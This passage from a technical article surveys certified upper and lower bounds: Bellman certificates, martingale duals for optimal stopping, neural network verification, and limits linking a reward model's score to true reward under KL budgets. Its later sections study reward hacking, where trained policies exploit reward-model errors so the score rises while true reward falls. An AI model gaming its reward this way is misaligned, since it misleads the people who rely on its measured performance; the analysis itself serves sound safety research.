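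Checking only the extreme cases can also miss the worst case. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, study how much reward a recommended treatment plan could lose when the transition probabilities are uncertain. In one three-state example, the loss is at most about 1.43 at the corners of the permitted range but about 1.63 at a point inside it. They prove that finding a violation of a loss limit is NP-hard in general, even if the plan recommends only one action per state.

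They avoid that search by computing an upper bound on the loss over regions that together cover every possible value of the uncertain parameters. In a study of blood pressure treatment, this method certified a choice of treatments for 93.6% of about 32 million adults who had more than one admissible option. The certificate guarantees that any sequence of choices loses at most 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years relative to the optimum, under every forecast in the model.

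The same idea works for learned value functions in control. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) divides the state space into cells and bounds the network's output over each cell, so a finite calculation covers infinitely many states. Smaller cells make the bounds tighter. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) certifies the error in a continuous-time version of Bellman's equation at every state and time. The value error is then a constant plus the certified error times the time remaining, which takes the place of δ/(1 − γ).

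By contrast, *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses samples to check a learned value function and gets a probabilistic guarantee. At a chosen confidence level, at most a small fraction of the states that the corrected function labels safe are unsafe. This guarantee is useful for a random starting state, but it is not an upper limit for an optimiser that may select the unsafe exceptions.

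Covering the state space takes much more computation as the number of dimensions grows. With ten cells per dimension, six dimensions require a million cells and a hundred require 10¹⁰⁰.

### Martingales and optimal stopping

In some problems, the designer can satisfy the dual condition by construction, without searching over states. The best-known case is optimal stopping, where a decision-maker watches a random process and chooses when to stop and collect the current payoff.

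One upper limit comes from letting the decision-maker see the future. Suppose stopping today pays 0.5 and waiting until tomorrow pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every rule earns 0.5 on average. With foresight, the decision-maker would wait only when tomorrow's payoff is 1, and would earn 0.75 on average.

A penalty can cancel the value of foresight. Let g_n be the payoff at date n, and let m_n be a martingale that starts at zero, which means that its expected next value always equals its current value, whatever has happened so far. For any stopping rule τ that does not use the future, the average of m_τ is zero. Therefore

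E[g_τ] = E[g_τ − m_τ] ≤ E[max over n of (g_n − m_n)].

Rogers introduced this dual for pricing options, and Haugh and Kogan did so separately. Brown, Smith and Sun extended it to general sequential decisions and called it information relaxation.

In the example, let the martingale be 0 today and c × (tomorrow's payoff − 0.5) tomorrow. The limit is exactly 0.5 with c = 1, 0.625 with c = 0.5, and 1 with c = −1, which has the wrong sign. All three limits are valid. But suppose a network's output is 0.1 higher than the c = 1 martingale on both days, so that it is 0.1 today and 0.1 + (tomorrow's payoff − 0.5) tomorrow. The process no longer starts at zero, and the formula returns 0.4, which is less than the payoff from stopping today.

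*DeepMartingale* (Ye and Wong, 2025) rules out that error through its architecture. Its assets follow Brownian motion, whose next increment averages zero given everything that has happened so far. A network takes the current time and asset prices as input, and the code multiplies its output by the next increment. The output is fixed before the increment arrives, so the product also averages zero for any weights. The sum of these products is therefore a true martingale, even if the network is poorly trained. Training adjusts the weights to lower the upper limit.

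In *Deep optimal stopping*, Becker, Cheridito and Jentzen (2018) start instead from a trained stopping rule, whose expected payoff is a lower limit on the optimal value. For an upper limit, they estimate what the rule would earn if it continued from each point on a simulated path, and build the martingale from those estimates. The estimates are noisy, but each uses fresh simulations of the future, so the errors average to zero given the path so far. Becker and colleagues prove that such noise loosens the upper limit but keeps it valid.

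Those fresh simulations take the most computation. Their experiments used 1,024 main paths, with 16,384 continuations from every date on each path. Ye and Wong's construction avoids these simulations. *A deep primal-dual BSDE method for optimal stopping problems* (2024) also avoids them, and builds a similar martingale from a network trained to predict gradients. *Duality and DeepMartingale for High-Dimensional Optimal Switching* (2026) extends the approach to decision-makers who can switch repeatedly between several modes.

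Ye and Wong priced the same option as Becker and colleagues. It pays the amount by which the most expensive of several assets exceeds 100, and its holder can exercise it only on fixed dates. The table shows the option's estimated prices when the assets all start at 100 but differ in volatility.

| Number of assets | Lower limit, Becker and colleagues | Upper limit, Becker and colleagues | Upper limit, Ye and Wong | Upper limit, rival method | Upper limit, no penalty |
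|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.80 | 19.81 | 20.06 | 19.88 | 36.68 |
| 10 | 104.69 | 104.79 | 105.84 | 105.88 | 152.15 |
| 50 | 227.39 | 228.39 | 231.02 | 285.91 | 286.99 |
| 100 | 302.09 | 303.44 | 307.32 | ran out of memory | 367.94 |
| 500 | 538.75 | 540.41 | not run | not run | not run |

With 500 assets, Becker and colleagues' upper and lower limits differ by 0.3%, and the upper limit took about 13 minutes to compute on a single graphics card. With 50 assets, Ye and Wong's upper limit is 1.6% above Becker and colleagues' lower limit.

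The rival method in the table trains a stopping rule and a martingale together. It did best among the learned martingales with two assets, but with 50 assets its training collapsed to a martingale close to zero. Its upper limit was still valid but about 26% above the lower limit, nearly the same as with no penalty.

These prices are averages over simulated paths, so they have sampling error. For two assets starting at 110, Becker and colleagues estimate an upper limit of 27.147 and a lower limit of 27.170, although the exact upper limit can't be below the exact lower limit. An auditor therefore needs an upper confidence limit, as with ln Z. The statistics are easier than for ln Z because the formula takes no logarithm after averaging and the estimate has no downward bias. But the confidence intervals assume that the averages are close to normally distributed, and the limit applies to the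 simulated market, not to real asset prices.

The inner maximisation is easy in a stopping problem because each path has only a few dates to compare. In other decision problems, the decision-maker with foresight has to choose a whole sequence of actions, which may be a hard non-convex problem. An incomplete search on each path could again give a number that is too low, even with a perfect martingale.

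### Bounding a trained network's output

Neural network verification is the problem of finding the largest output that a fixed, trained network can produce over a set of inputs. For an image classifier, the input set may contain every small alteration of one image, and the output may be the wrong label's score minus the right label's. If an upper limit on that difference is below zero, no alteration in the set can make the classifier score the wrong label above the right one.

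Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, write the network as a list of constraints, each requiring one layer's values to be the correct function of the previous layer's. Every constraint gets a multiplier, which may have either sign because the constraints are equalities. When the network runs on an actual input, all the constraints hold, so the terms they add to the Lagrangian are zero. The maximum of the Lagrangian is therefore at least the network's largest output, whatever the multipliers are.

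A small network shows the calculation. The input x lies between −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons receive z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, and the network adds their outputs, so it computes the absolute value of x and its largest output is 1. With a multiplier λ₁ on the first constraint and λ₂ on the second, the Lagrangian is

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) + λ₁(x − z₁) + λ₂(−x − z₂).

In the inner maximisation, x, z₁ and z₂ vary independently between −1 and 1, so the problem splits into three one-variable problems, each solved by comparing a few points. The limit is 2 if both multipliers are zero and exactly 1 if both are 0.5. If a badly trained network supplies 0.3 and 0.6, the limit is 1.6, and if it supplies −1 and −1, the limit is 4, but none of these limits is below the true maximum.

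The same method applies to large networks. The verifier computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer, then solves a small problem for each neuron within its range. Finding the exact maximum output is NP-hard, but the dual function is convex in the multipliers. Dvijotham and colleagues can improve the multipliers step by step and stop at any time with a valid upper limit on the output.

Wong and Kolter use a related method in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). They replace each ReLU with linear constraints and show that one backward pass through a slightly modified network computes a feasible solution of the dual problem. Every choice of the remaining free variables gives a valid limit, so they can also train a classifier to improve the limit.

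A second network can supply the multipliers directly. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) uses a verifier network that receives the classifier's activations and outputs the multipliers.

The two networks train together. The classifier learns to label images correctly, and the verifier learns to lower the upper limit. Checking a new image then takes one pass through each network instead of a separate optimisation. The paper explains that this needs a dual with no constraints on the multipliers, because a network's outputs are approximate and would rarely satisfy exact constraints.

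### The gap that better multipliers cannot close

Even the best multipliers can leave a duality gap. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate neurons, for x between −1 and 1. Its output is always 0, but the inner maximisation lets the two neurons receive different inputs, so the lowest dual value is 0.5. For ReLU networks, *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) reports that the dual of Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues is equivalent to the dual of a convex relaxation of the network. The gap therefore comes from that relaxation.

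Branch-and-bound can close the gap. In the example, the verifier splits the inputs into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. Each ReLU is linear on each half, so both limits fall to 0. But k undecided neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) combines this splitting with multipliers computed by a backward pass to verify properties that compare a network's behaviour on related inputs.

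The 2018 papers verified classifiers of small images, up to the 32-by-32-pixel photographs in CIFAR-10. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 described above applies certificates to controllers and low-dimensional physical systems. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), for example, cites α,β-CROWN, an open-source verifier that combines fast bound propagation with branch-and-bound. These applications are much simpler than verifying a reward model with billions of weights that reads arbitrary text.

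### What someone has to check

| Method | What the network supplies | What needs checking | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman inequality | A value for every state | The inequality at every state and action, or an upper bound on its worst violation | Covering the state space, which grows exponentially with its dimension |
| Martingale | A penalty for using the future | That each increment averages zero given the past, which the architecture can guarantee | Simulated paths, and an exact inner maximum on each path |
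| Network verification | Multipliers for each layer | The range of every neuron and the small maximisation for each one | About one pass through the network per set of multipliers, but possibly exponential time to close the gap |

The martingale check takes the least computation, but it needs randomness from outside the policy. When a language model writes a single response, the only randomness is in its own choice of tokens. There is no outside randomness to reveal, so the inner problem is still a search over all responses. The check would better suit a long conversation with random user replies or tool results, provided the auditor had a trustworthy simulator of them.

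### A reward model over all possible text

Bounding a language reward model would probably require network verification. The discrete input is not the main obstacle, because Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues allow any input set over which a linear function is easy to maximise. Text qualifies because the best token can be chosen separately at each position. With 500 positions, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, the maximisation takes about 66 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do quickly.

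The layers after that are much harder. Attention multiplies activations together, so the inner maximisation no longer splits neuron by neuron, and the verifier has to use looser bounds on the products. The ranges are also wide when any token may appear at any position, and the looseness can build up from layer to layer. Splitting cases offers little help at this size, because a model with 32 layers and 11,000 hidden units in each has about 176 million unit activations for a 500-token response.

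A crude limit requires none of this. Many transformer reward models normalise their final activations and then compute the score as a weighted sum of them. If the d activations have a root mean square of at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the score to √d times the length of the weight vector, plus any constant term. With 4,096 activations, a weight vector of length 1 and no constant term, no text can score above 64.

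That is enough to make the earlier sampling method work without an assumed maximum. In the example where the highest of 1,000 sampled scores was 2, raising the maximum from 10 to 64 raises the limit at 1 nat from about 4.2 to about 18.9. A verifier that lowered the certified maximum from 64 to 10 would therefore be valuable even if it didn't find the exact maximum.

A maximum over all text still does not account for how unlikely the highest-scoring responses are. To account for this, an auditor could divide the responses into groups, compute each group's exact probability under the reference model, and use a verifier to bound the highest score in each group. Replacing every score with its group's bound cannot lower Z. In the two-letter example, grouping responses by their first letter gives a limit of 0.689 at 1 nat, compared with the exact 0.357, because the auditor has to treat every response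 that starts with "a" as a success. Longer prefixes would tighten the limit, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even two-token prefixes make about a billion groups for each prompt.

A learned V could replace the groups, but a verifier would then have to check the KL version of the Bellman inequality at every prefix. That check jointly involves the value network, the reference model's next-token probabilities and, at the last token, the reward model, which makes it infeasible for today's large models. Training a small reward model together with its verifier, as Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues did for image classifiers, looks more promising than verifying a large one afterwards.

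## What a limit on the reward model's score implies for the true objective

Every limit so far applies to the reward model's score. A policy's score can stay below such a limit while its true reward falls, because a reward model gives some bad responses high scores and training pushes the policy toward them. An auditor also needs a limit on the reward model's error to say anything about the true reward.

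### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as optimisation raises a reward model's score. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of the pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO.

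Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The gain in gold reward closely followed

d(a − bd) for best-of-n, and d(a − b ln d) for PPO,

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. By these formulas, the whole gain is gone at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for PPO. The proxy's score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Even the policies whose gold reward had collapsed obeyed the upper limit on the proxy's score at their KL.

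Gao and colleagues point out that their gold model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, so the experiment does not measure any overoptimisation caused by that mismatch. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble human judges.

Later work found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO formula to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape.

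*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, repeats the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asks how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Its theory gives an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{ε, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true rewards and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term is the square-root limit. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the second term only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

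The peak gold reward in the experiments did grow about this slowly. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well, though the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The paper recommends setting the KL budget at about ln(pM). With 300,000 comparisons, that is 12.6 nats if p = 1 but 8.0 if p = 0.01, and nobody has measured p for a real set of prompts. The theory also assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, which rules out the generalisation reward models are meant to provide. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples, without trained policies or human labels.

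### An upper limit on the error

Let r* be the true reward and e = r − r* the reward model's error. The proof of the KL limit works for any function of the response, so it also works for e. Every policy within the budget satisfies

E_π[e] ≤ βε + β ln E_π0[exp(e/β)].

Since the true reward is the score minus the error, this gives a lower limit on true reward:

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r] − βε − β ln E_π0[exp(e/β)].

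In the 0-or-1 example, the reference model scores 1 with probability 0.01. Suppose that a tenth of the responses that score 1 have a true reward of 0. The error is then 1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, and no policy within 1 nat of the reference model can have an expected error above 0.221. The reweighted policy at β = 0.25 scores 0.355, so its true reward is at least 0.134. The reference model's true reward is 0.009, so the reweighted policy is guaranteed to be better.

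The policy's actual true reward is 0.320. The lower limit is loose because it allows for a policy that uses all its allowed KL to favour the mis-scored responses, and such a policy could not reach the measured score of 0.355. An auditor can rule out that policy by adding the measured score as another constraint with its own multiplier, which raises the lower limit to 0.296. A policy that scores close to the upper limit has almost no KL left for favouring mis-scored responses.

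Rare large errors can make the limit useless. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in a million by 100 and scores all the others correctly. The average error under the reference model is 0.0001, but a policy within 1 nat of the reference model can have an average error of 9.5. An audit of 10,000 labelled responses would miss the problem 99% of the time. If the error has a heavy upper tail, as in Kwa and colleagues' construction, the limit is infinite.

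Gao and colleagues show that if the true reward and the error are independent and normal, a fixed share of every gain in score is a gain in true reward, so the true reward never falls. Error of this kind therefore cannot explain the fall in gold reward. In their best-of-n formula, the error also grows in proportion to the KL at large budgets. A sub-Gaussian error can grow only with the square root of the KL, so the error probably had a heavier tail, although measurements up to 10 nats can't settle this.

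### The labelled data this needs

To estimate the limit on error, an auditor needs responses from the reference model with numerical true rewards on the same scale as the scores. Pairwise preferences are not enough, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that standard reward-model training teaches the model which response people prefer but not by how much, so the error can be arbitrarily large even when the training loss is as low as possible.

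The number of labels needed grows quickly as the error limit gets smaller, for the same reason as in the earlier sampling results. Suppose the error is known to be at most 1 and every labelled response has none. Certifying with 95% confidence that no policy within 1 nat has an expected error above 0.2 takes about 5,400 labels. Lowering the limit to 0.1 takes about 1.7 million.

An auditor who can get true labels can more simply label the finished policy's own responses. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a sample of 1,000 gives a 95% lower confidence limit about 0.04 below the sample average. For a single finished policy, this takes far less work than the dual limit, which is worth computing only when the auditor wants a guarantee before training or one that covers every policy within the budget.

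### Exponential sensitivity and shared mistakes

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the policy that is optimal for the true reward with the policy that is optimal for the score, at the same β. The second is the first with every response reweighted by exp(e/β), where e is how much the score overrates the response. Overrating a response by 1 multiplies its weight by about 55 at β = 0.25 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1, which is why reward-model errors are so damaging when the KL penalty is weak.

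They conclude that the loss of true reward grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. The weights do grow this way, but the loss can never exceed the range of the true reward. Some errors help at a fixed β. If the reward model doubles every true reward in the original 0-or-1 example, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 earns an average true reward of 0.355 instead of 0.069, because it moves further from the reference model. At equal KL, the two rewards would give the same policy.

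They also prove that the two policies' true rewards differ by at most a constant times the root-mean-square error under the reference model. If scores and true rewards are at most 1 in absolute value and β is 0.25, the constant can be as high as 11,900 times the standard deviation of the true reward. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a root-mean-square error of 0.001, the limit on the difference can then be as high as 1.2, which is useless if true rewards lie between 0 and 1, because they can't differ by more than 1 anyway.

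A common remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of models grows, the true reward of the ensemble's optimal policy converges to that of the policy trained on the models' shared average. The gap shrinks like 1/√n for n models. The policy trained on the shared average is the best one for the true reward if the models' mistakes average out to zero, but averaging does not remove a mistake that the models share.

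Suppose half of the error variance is shared across models and the other half is independent. Ten models reduce the error's standard deviation to 74% of that of a single model, and adding more models cannot reduce it below about 71%. For normal errors with mean zero, the dual limit on error falls by the same factor. The theorem assumes the models are independent draws from some training process, but developers often fine-tune them all from the same base model, which makes shared mistakes likely. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments, but they cite some in which ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

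### From the score to the true reward

Mroueh proves two results that connect the score to the true reward. The first is for the policy that is optimal for the score at a given β, and it is equivalent to

E_π[e] ≥ β ln Z_r(β) − β ln Z_r*(β),

where the two partition functions use the score and the true reward. This is a lower limit on the error, so it gives an upper limit on the true reward and no assurance of quality. In the example with mis-scored responses, the policy's error is at least 0.009, while its actual error is 0.036. Mroueh uses the result to explain why the true reward lags behind the score when the reward model overrates responses far from the reference model.

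The second result covers best-of-n and assumes that the error is at most η in size for every possible response. The true gain then differs from the gain in score by at most 2η times the total variation distance, a bound of 1.62η for n = 20. This does give a lower limit on true reward. But the assumption must hold even for nonsense that no labeller has seen, and an adversarial search could disprove this but not confirm it.

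### A guarantee for correlated rewards

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the worst-case error with a correlation. Let ρ be the correlation between the score and the true reward over the reference model's responses, and assume that it is positive. Let G be the policy's gain in score, measured in standard deviations of the score under the reference model. Then

true gain ≥ (σ*/ρ) [G − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)],

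where σ* is the standard deviation of the true reward and χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. The proof has three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model.
2. Subtract ρ times the true reward from the score. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ².
3. By the earlier chi-squared limit, the policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Rearranging gives the result.

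Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improve the limit by using Lagrangian duality. They look for the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the score, and find

true gain ≥ σ* [ρG − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − G²)].

The set of such rewards is not convex, because their variance is fixed, but weak duality still applies. The new limit is never looser than the old one. Both are positive in exactly the same cases, so the same policies are certain to improve on the reference model under either limit.

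The table compares these results for the policy that scores 0.355 in the example with mis-scored responses.

| Method | What it implies about the true reward, which is 0.320 |
|---|---|
| Dual limit on the error, 1 nat | At least 0.134 |
| The same, with the measured score as a constraint | At least 0.296 |
| Correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues | At least 0.245 |
| Correlation, Liu and colleagues | At least 0.320 |
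| Transfer from the score, Mroueh | At most 0.347 |

The last lower limit is exact here because the policy boosts all responses that score 1 equally. The correlation in the example is also high, at 0.948.

Heavier optimisation needs a much higher correlation ρ for the guarantee to hold. With normally distributed scores, it certifies an improvement from best-of-20 if ρ is above 0.79, but from best-of-10,000 only if ρ is above 0.998. Estimating ρ from samples also misses rare errors. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, an otherwise exact reward model that overrates one response in a million by 100 still has a correlation of about 0.995, and most samples would give an estimate of 1.

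The guarantee does not cover policies that produce responses the reference model never does. Even when it applies, its lower limit may be too low to be useful. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct examples in which some policy improves both rewards but the lower limit is never positive.

Their experiments still support limiting chi-squared divergence. In the language-model experiment, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. This difference is smaller than the variation across the KL runs, so the main finding is that either penalty prevents the drop.

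For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the penalty should apply to the states an agent reaches as well as the actions it chooses. In simulated insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

### What a score limit is good for

The strongest argument for a score limit is that it is available before training and helps a developer choose a KL budget. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using the frontier to find the KL needed to reach a target reward, and a smaller budget limits how much errors can grow. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so a budget tuned on a small model may also work for a larger one.

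An auditor can also use a valid limit to detect faults. If a policy's measured score is reliably above the limit, the policy has drifted further than reported, or the reward model or the mix of prompts has changed. When a policy's score is close to the limit, the policy must be close to the reweighted reference model, whose behaviour the auditor can study without training a model.

The objection to this limit is that it applies to the reward model's score rather than the true objective. A policy that exploits the reward model's mistakes stays within the limit like any other policy, so the limit can't reveal the exploitation. Getting closer to the limit may not help users either. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy's score at a given KL but brought no measurable improvement in gold reward, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings.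 The shortfall of GRPO and PPO in the Apple experiments is therefore in score, and any score gained by closing it might come only from the reward model's errors.

KL budgets also don't transfer between training methods. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so a budget tuned on best-of-n could stop PPO long before its gold reward peaks.

The objection is right about what the score limit proves, and it rules out any safety claim based on that limit alone. The score limit is still useful for planning and for catching faults, but a claim about harm needs a limit on harm itself, which the same dual formula provides. In the earlier example, where the reference model produces harmful responses with probability 0.005, a KL budget of 0.071 nats guarantees that no policy within the budget produces them with probability above 5%, whatever reward it was trained on. That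 budget also lowers the highest achievable score from 0.357 to about 0.067. A direct constraint on harmfulness achieved the same 5% cap and lowered the score by only 0.023, but it relies on a harmfulness score that may have errors of its own.
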